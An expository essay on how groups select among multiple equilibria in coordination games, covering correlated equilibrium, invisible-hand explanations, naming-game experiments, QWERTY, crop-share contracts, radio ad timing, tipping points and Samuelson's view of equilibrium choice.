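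A light that sometimes shows red to both drivers can do better than either. Suppose it is equally likely to show red to both, green to the first only, or green to the second only. A driver who sees red thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the other has red too. Stopping then gives an average payoff of (6 + 2)/2 = 4, and going gives (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5, so the driver stops. A driver who sees green goes, knowing that the other has red and will stop. Nobody crashes, and each driver averages (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5. This works only because neither driver can see the other's light. If they could, each would want to go whenever both had red.

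Correlated equilibrium adds to the equilibria players must choose among. In the running stag hunt, a device could always recommend Hare, always recommend Stag, or toss a coin and recommend the same choice to both hunters. Following the device is a correlated equilibrium in each case. Players can also ignore the device, as they can ignore cheap talk, and correlated equilibrium does not explain why they would follow one recommendation and disregard another.

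Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio tested the effect of public, non-binding suggestions about which equilibrium to play. Crawford calls this "0-sided" communication because the players themselves said nothing. In a game with three equally good, symmetric equilibria, players coordinated 98 per cent of the time when the experimenter suggested one of them and 40 per cent of the time without a suggestion. But when the experimenter suggested an equilibrium that paid everyone less than another, players coordinated on it only 17 to 25 per cent of the time. When the suggested equilibrium treated the players unequally, they coordinated on it 16 per cent of the time.

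In theory, following each of these suggestions was a best response for anyone who expected the others to follow it. The players evidently didn't expect that when they could see a better or fairer outcome. A public suggestion seems to work like a focal point. It can settle a choice between equilibria that are equally good for everyone, but anything else that stands out, including the payoffs, can lead players to choose differently.

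## Whether an invisible hand leads to the better equilibrium

Somebody has to install a traffic light, but nobody planned most of the words, customs and standards that people coordinate on. The invisible hand that produced these conventions may or may not serve people well.

### How the phrase became a type of explanation

Adam Smith's best-known use of the phrase, in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), describes a merchant who seeks only private gain but is led by an invisible hand to serve the public as well. The result is both unintended and beneficial. The philosopher Robert Nozick separated these two ideas. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that people who bought protection from private firms could end up with something close to a state, although none of them had set out to create one. He called this an invisible-hand explanation because it explains a pattern that looks designed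 without assuming that anyone intended it.

In *Invisible-Hand Explanations*, Nozick (1994) called the notion of an invisible hand descriptive, not normative. He added that a pattern that can arise this way may be undesirable, and that conscious intervention might sometimes do better.

In 1978, Edna Ullmann-Margalit divided invisible-hand explanations into two kinds, which Curren (1987) describes in *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered*. An aggregate explanation starts before a pattern exists and shows how people's separate actions add up to it. In a functional-evolutionary explanation, which resembles natural selection, an institution lasts because it is useful to the society that has it. For example, the rain ceremonies of the Hopi might have lasted because they brought scattered members of the group together.

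An aggregate explanation gives no reason to think that the result is useful. Ullmann-Margalit (1997), in *The Invisible Hand And The Cunning Of Reason*, argued that conservatives who invoke the invisible hand against social planners fail to distinguish between the two kinds of invisible-hand explanation.

One of her main examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Seventy people, half of them black and half white, live in a row in random order. Each wants their own colour not to be in the minority among their own house and the four houses on each side. Anyone dissatisfied moves to the nearest place that meets this condition. After two rounds of moves everyone is satisfied, but the row has split into six segregated clusters that nobody specifically wanted.

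The same 70 people would also be satisfied if black and white households alternated along the whole row, since nobody would then be in a local minority. So the model has both segregated and integrated equilibria, and people's wishes alone don't determine which one they reach.

Curren objects that an account of how a pattern arose doesn't by itself explain why it lasts. Game theory explains the two separately, using learning for how a pattern arises and equilibrium for why it lasts.

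The philosopher David Lewis had already applied this idea to language in *Convention* (1969). People could not have agreed on the meanings of the first words, because they would have needed a language to do so. Lewis answered that they only needed to expect the same behaviour from each other, and that a precedent could create this expectation. He counted a pattern of behaviour as a convention only if some other pattern would also have worked.

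Robert Sugden extended the approach to property in *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (1986). In a later article he described a Yorkshire fishing village where the first person on the shore after high tide could pile up driftwood and claim it by putting two stones on top. Others respected the claim until two more tides had passed. A simple rule that people can easily carry over from a similar situation may spread faster than a better one, and Sugden did not argue that the conventions that spread are the ones that serve people best.

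### Invisible hand games

CORE Econ's economics textbook takes the opposite approach and builds the good outcome into the definition. In *Best responses in the rice–cassava game*, an invisible hand game has a single Nash equilibrium, which is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other outcome would make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. In its example, two farmers, Anil and Bala, each grow the crop that suits their land, and each earns 6, the most either could earn in the game.

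The textbook then changes the payoffs so that prices fall sharply if both farmers grow the same crop.

| | Bala grows rice | Bala grows cassava |
|---|---|---|
| **Anil grows rice** | 2, 3 | 4, 4 |
| **Anil grows cassava** | 6, 6 | 3, 2 |

It is still an equilibrium for each farmer to grow the crop that suits his land, but it is now also an equilibrium for each to grow the other crop, with a payoff of 4 each. CORE Econ's *Coordination games and conflicts of interest* gives a hypothetical case in which Bala's father was good at growing cassava, so the family kept growing it on land better suited to rice. Anil responds by growing rice, and neither gains by switching alone. The textbook therefore doesn't call this an invisible hand game.

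The good equilibrium is the easier one to reach in this example. Anil should grow cassava if he thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that Bala will grow rice, and the same threshold applies to Bala. A farmer who leaves the good equilibrium on his own loses 4, while one who leaves the bad equilibrium on his own loses only 1, so the good equilibrium is risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant. Even so, if the farmers start in the bad equilibrium and each is sure that the other will grow the same crop as last year, they will stay there.

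In the stag hunt, these losses are reversed. None of the processes described earlier always reaches the better equilibrium. Large groups can drift to low effort. Noisy learning can favour the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but rare mistakes often favour the risk-dominant one.

### Agreeing on a name

There is good experimental evidence that conventions can arise without a designer. For *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, Centola and Baronchelli (2015) recruited people online and showed everyone in a group the same picture of a face. In each round, players were paired at random, and each typed a name for the face without seeing their partner's answer. They earned 50 cents if the names matched and lost 25 cents if they didn't. After each round, players saw only their own and their partner's choices. They didn't know how many others were playing, and they earned nothing extra if the whole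 group agreed.

The researchers varied who could meet whom. In one version, players sat on a ring and played only with their four nearest neighbours. In another, each player had four partners from random places in the group. In the third, anyone could meet anyone else.

| Groups of 24 | Four partners, on a ring or at random | Anyone can meet anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Early rounds | Neighbours on the ring match quickly, up to half the time by round 4 | Few matches |
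| Later rounds | Matches never exceed 75% | Matches reach 100% |
| Most popular name | A third of the group on average | Everyone by rounds 20 to 22 |

People who kept meeting the same partners soon agreed with them on a name, but different parts of the network used different names. When anyone could meet anyone, players disagreed more often at first, and no local names formed. Every such group eventually settled on one name, including groups of 48 and a group of 96.

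This result is compatible with Ellison's model, in which Hare spread quickly among neighbours because people on the border between the two conventions did better with Hare. When two names are equally good, someone on the border has no reason to prefer either, so the border can stay in roughly the same place for a long time.

Focal points probably don't explain the agreement. Players suggested more names than there were people in the group, and the results were the same when they had to choose from ten arbitrary names listed in a different order for each player. In The Daily Pennsylvanian's *the name game* (2015), Baronchelli compared the process to the invisible hand, because people who try only to agree locally produce a convention without anyone directing them. But players earned the same amount whichever name they agreed on, so the experiment could not test whether groups find the better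 of two conventions.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeated the task with groups of 24 language-model agents, and each group also settled on a single name. Some names won much more often than others, even with models that had shown no preference in their first choices.

People can also create a system of signs. *The emergence of consensus* describes an experiment by Bruno Galantucci in which pairs had to meet in one of several connected rooms on a screen. They could communicate only through a trackpad that made ordinary writing impossible. The pairs invented signs based on position, movement or other cues, and built new signs on the ones they already had.

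A convention can outlast the conditions that produced it. In *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, Mohan and Biro (2026) had pairs of people play a colour-matching game, and the pairs developed arbitrary rankings of the colours to decide what to choose. They kept to these rankings even when they could see each other's screens, which allowed a possibly simpler strategy. Pairs given more information took longer to form conventions.

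According to *Evolution of language*, a study of naming on eBay, results from small laboratory groups are hard to generalise. In the name experiment, for example, the organisers decided who could meet whom, and this determined whether one convention or several emerged.

### Keyboards, crop shares and radio commercials

Outside the laboratory, researchers can see what people do but usually not what those people would have earned by doing something else. This makes it hard to tell a bad equilibrium from a good one, or even to be sure that people are playing a coordination game.

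#### The QWERTY keyboard

In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that the standard keyboard is an inferior convention that survives because of its early lead. Typists learned the layout that offices used, and offices bought machines that typists could use, so each had a reason to stay with QWERTY as long as the other did. August Dvorak designed a rival layout in the 1930s, and David cited US Navy experiments in which the efficiency gain from switching to it paid for a typist's retraining within ten days of full-time work.

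Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found the Navy study poorly documented and noted that Dvorak may have been involved in it. In a 1956 government study, typists who switched to Dvorak's keyboard needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. After that they improved more slowly than QWERTY typists who also received extra training. Other studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cited found that Dvorak's layout had an advantage of only a few per cent.

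The size of the advantage matters. If retraining takes 100 hours and then makes someone 5 per cent faster, they have to type for about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, to recover the time. Keeping QWERTY could then be sensible even if everyone could switch together. The keyboard's history shows how an early lead could preserve a standard, but we can't call the result a coordination failure unless the alternative was worth switching to.

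Typists today can change their keyboard layout in their computer's settings, but few do. That suggests the gains from switching are small, although someone who often uses other people's keyboards still has a reason to stay with the standard layout.

#### Crop shares in Illinois

Landowners in Illinois often take a share of the tenant's crop instead of a fixed rent. Peyton Young and Mary Burke studied these contracts in *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts* (2001). Nearly all the contracts used one of a few simple divisions, even though soil quality varies a great deal and tenants might be expected to accept a smaller share of a better harvest. Tenants usually kept half the crop in the north of the state and three fifths or two thirds in the south.

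Suppose one field yields a crop worth $600 an acre, and another yields $400 for the same work. If both landowners split the crop equally with their tenants, the first tenant gets $300 an acre and the second gets $200. The landowner with better soil could ask for more than half. Young and Burke attribute the uniform shares to local custom, in which people expect the usual share and may refuse anything less.

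Differences in soil between north and south could explain some of the regional pattern, but not why terms vary so little within a region or change abruptly between regions. The contracts are therefore good evidence of convention. They don't show whether another convention would be better, and landowners and tenants would probably disagree about that, as the players do in the battle of the sexes.

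#### The timing of radio commercials

Many listeners change station when a commercial break starts. If all stations have their breaks at the same time, these listeners can't avoid the commercials by switching, so stations may want to coordinate. Andrew Sweeting tested this in *The Strategic Timing Incentives of Commercial Radio Stations* (2009), using airplay records from music stations across the United States.

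Stations might choose the same time for reasons unrelated to what other stations do, such as how audience surveys divide up the hour. But a reason common to all stations should produce the same timing in every market, so Sweeting used differences between local markets to separate the explanations.

For example, suppose stations can have their break at either 10 or 5 minutes before the hour. In half of the cities, 70 per cent of stations choose the earlier time, and in the other half, 70 per cent choose the later one. Across the country the two times are equally popular, as if stations were choosing at random, but within each city the stations cluster on one time. We would expect this pattern if coordination has two equilibria and different cities have reached different ones.

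Sweeting found that stations want to play their commercials at the same time, and that this incentive is much stronger in smaller markets and during commuting hours. Listeners change station more at those hours, which supports his explanation. He used a model to infer the incentives from the stations' choices, so his estimate of their strength depends on the model being roughly right.

The existence of several equilibria helped the researcher here, because if theory had predicted the same timing in every city, the researcher could not have distinguished coordination from a common cause. Which equilibrium is better depends on whose interests count. Coordination helps stations and advertisers by making commercials harder to avoid, but many listeners want to avoid them.

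### How a population leaves a poor equilibrium

*Coordination Failure*, an encyclopedia article, concludes that people in the worse of two equilibria have to move together, so policy or collective action has a role. Similarly, *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* says that people may share reasons to change a norm, but those who move early are often worse off for doing so.

#### A planned switch

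One example in Wang's (2025) lecture notes, *Coordination*, is Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967. Neighbouring countries already drove on the right, and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left, as is usual where people keep right. Yet about 83 per cent of voters in a 1955 referendum chose to keep driving on the left.

A driver who moved to the right a day early would have risked a head-on crash. The government therefore publicised the date and time of the change so widely that each driver could expect the others to know them. On the day, it banned most traffic for several hours, had the remaining vehicles stop and change sides shortly before five o'clock, and let them move off at five. From then on, keeping right was each driver's best response, so the new convention needed little enforcement.

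Planners made the change, but people maintain the result as they would an unplanned convention. The change also depended on an authority that everyone expected everyone else to obey, and on a single moment when all drivers could switch. A country that sets a date for people to start trusting each other on joint projects can't be sure that they will.

#### Committed minorities

A small minority can sometimes change a convention by refusing to follow it. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested this with the naming task in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, the experiment had ten groups of 20 people. Once a group had agreed on a name, people working for the experimenters began to use a different one, whatever their partners did. They consistently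 overturned the established name when they made up about a quarter of the group or more, but failed when there were fewer of them.

A minority of a quarter can be enough to change the name because partners are random. Everyone else still meets people using the old name most of the time, but some happen to meet several members of the minority in a row and switch. Others then meet these converts as well.

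We can estimate the tipping point by assuming that each person in a large population remembers their last 12 meetings and chooses the name that came up more often, tossing a coin if there is a tie. Under these assumptions, the tipping point is a committed minority of about 24 per cent. With a minority of 20 per cent, use of the new name levels off at about 21 per cent of the population, but with 25 per cent it slowly passes 30 per cent and then spreads to everyone.

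This figure depends on the two names being equally good. The table applies the same rule to the running stag hunt example, where a hunter chooses Stag only if at least 10 of their last 12 meetings were with stag hunters.

| Change | Committed share needed |
|---|---|
| From one name to an equally good one | about 24% |
| From Hare to Stag | about 60% |
| From Stag to Hare | about 3% |

A few stubborn hare hunters could therefore end stag hunting, but most of the population would have to be committed stag hunters to bring it back. Committed minorities can cause change, but they don't make it likely that the change will be an improvement. The best-known estimate of how large a minority is needed, 25 per cent, doesn't always hold. Ashery and colleagues cite models that put the tipping point anywhere from 10 to 40 per cent, and observational studies in which minorities as small as 0.3 per cent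 set off large changes.

#### When change fails

In the naming task, nobody had a reason to prefer the new name. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) studied groups in which people gradually came to prefer a new option but faced a penalty for choosing differently from the others. If the new option is worth 2 more to everyone but choosing it alone carries a penalty of 3, nobody wants to go first, although everyone would gain 2 if they switched together.

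A threshold model, which compares the benefit of the new option with the cost of not conforming, correctly predicted whether a group would abandon the harmful norm in 96 per cent of cases. Many groups kept the norm. Letting members set the penalty for nonconformity themselves did not prevent this, because they set it too high. Most groups did change when an intervention helped them reach a shared understanding that they would benefit. The people who started a change tended to be more tolerant of risk and more averse to conformity than others.

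The bad norm persisted even though these groups had a better equilibrium available and knew their own payoffs. This is strong evidence against the claim that separate choices reliably produce good outcomes. A shared understanding succeeded, which suggests that people's doubts about each other were a large part of the problem.

#### Changing the odds

A government can also make the better option less risky. Suppose it promises to pay 3 to anyone who hunts stag alone. Stag then becomes the better choice at 50 per cent confidence that others will hunt stag too, instead of 80. If the promise persuades everyone to hunt stag, the government never has to pay. Raising the promised payment above 4 would remove the Hare equilibrium, since a hunter would always do better with Stag. Deposit insurance similarly gives people less reason to withdraw their money when they think others might.

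Most policies cost something even when they work. Ennis and Keister (2001), in *Optimal Policy with Probabilistic Equilibrium Selection*, therefore treat the choice as a problem of averages. If a policy τ gives the good equilibrium a probability π(τ), and people's payoffs in the good and bad equilibria are G(τ) and B(τ), the government should choose τ to maximise

π(τ) G(τ) + [1 − π(τ)] B(τ).

The probability of reaching each equilibrium comes from a learning process in which early chance events can lead people to either one. A policy that makes an option less risky makes its equilibrium more likely.

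For example, suppose a group of hunters has an even chance of reaching Stag or Hare, for an average payoff of 4.5. One policy raises the chance of Stag to 80 per cent but lowers each hunter's payoff by 0.1, for an average of 4.7. Another guarantees Stag but lowers each payoff by 0.4, for an average of 4.6. The first policy is better than either the guarantee or no policy, even though it leaves a one in five chance of the bad equilibrium and makes the good one slightly less valuable.

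Ennis and Keister applied their approach to a debate about whether to tax online shopping less than other shopping, so that enough people would take it up to make it efficient. To use the formula, a government needs to know how much a policy changes the odds, which is hard to measure when each country reaches an equilibrium only once.

### Samuelson on choosing an equilibrium

The first welfare theorem supports the welfare claim about the invisible hand in competitive markets. By this theorem, every market equilibrium is Pareto efficient under certain conditions, including that no buyer or seller can influence prices and that nobody's trades directly affect outsiders. If such a market has several equilibria, whichever one it reaches will be efficient.

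Samuelson (2016) observed that game theory has not produced an equivalent of the invisible hand. The stag hunt shows why no equivalent can hold for all games, since one of its equilibria is worse for everybody than the other. A theorem would have to exclude such games by its assumptions, as the CORE textbook does with its definition.

Samuelson considered other ways to deal with multiple equilibria. One is to infer from data which equilibrium people are playing, usually by assuming that they play the same one throughout. Another is to accept that a model should sometimes have more than one. In the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, the banker George Bailey begs his customers not to withdraw all their money. In Samuelson's paraphrase, Bailey tells them that the bank fails in one equilibrium and survives in another, and that they should try for the second. A model with a single equilibrium would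 leave out the reason for the speech.

When the results do depend on a particular equilibrium, Samuelson argues that choosing it is part of building the model. This follows from what he calls the instrumental view of game theory, in which a game is a deliberate approximation that leaves out much of the real situation. The older, classical view treats the game as a complete description, so the solution should follow from the game and the players' rationality. Samuelson points out that Harsanyi and Selten's theory, which belongs to the classical view, can't explain why people in Britain drive on the left.

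His main example is a market with room for one firm. A firm that stays out gets 0, a firm that enters alone earns 1, and if both enter, each loses 1. In two of the equilibria, one firm enters and the other stays out. In the third, each enters with probability 1/2, so they both lose money a quarter of the time.

Samuelson would expect two strangers in a laboratory, with nothing to tell them apart, to play the mixed equilibrium, if they play an equilibrium at all. He would expect only one of two real firms to enter, perhaps because it got there first or already has a better distribution network. The payoff table leaves out these facts, but an economist who studies the industry can include them by choosing the equilibrium in which that firm enters.

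The obvious objection is that this gives up prediction from the game alone. If economists choose the equilibrium after seeing what happened, they can explain almost anything. Samuelson mentions the common complaint that a theory has no predictive power if it allows any outcome. The problem is especially serious when patient players meet repeatedly, because almost any outcome can then be an equilibrium. He also says that game theory lost momentum in the study of industries once people came to think that a determined modeller could build a model to explain any behaviour.

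Samuelson answers partly that the classical approach didn't produce the predictions either. Theorists proposed more and more refinements without reaching a consensus, and evolutionary models did not consistently support any of them. Markets can also have many equilibria, and economists have not abandoned the theory of markets for that reason.

That doesn't fully answer the objection, because the failure of one method isn't evidence for another. Predictions based on history must also be able to fail, so the modeller must say in advance which facts will decide the equilibrium. The prediction that a new farm lease in northern Illinois will split the crop equally can be wrong, and so can the prediction that a group will stay near its first median. But both require observing earlier behaviour, and on Samuelson's view we should not expect the payoffs alone to be enough.
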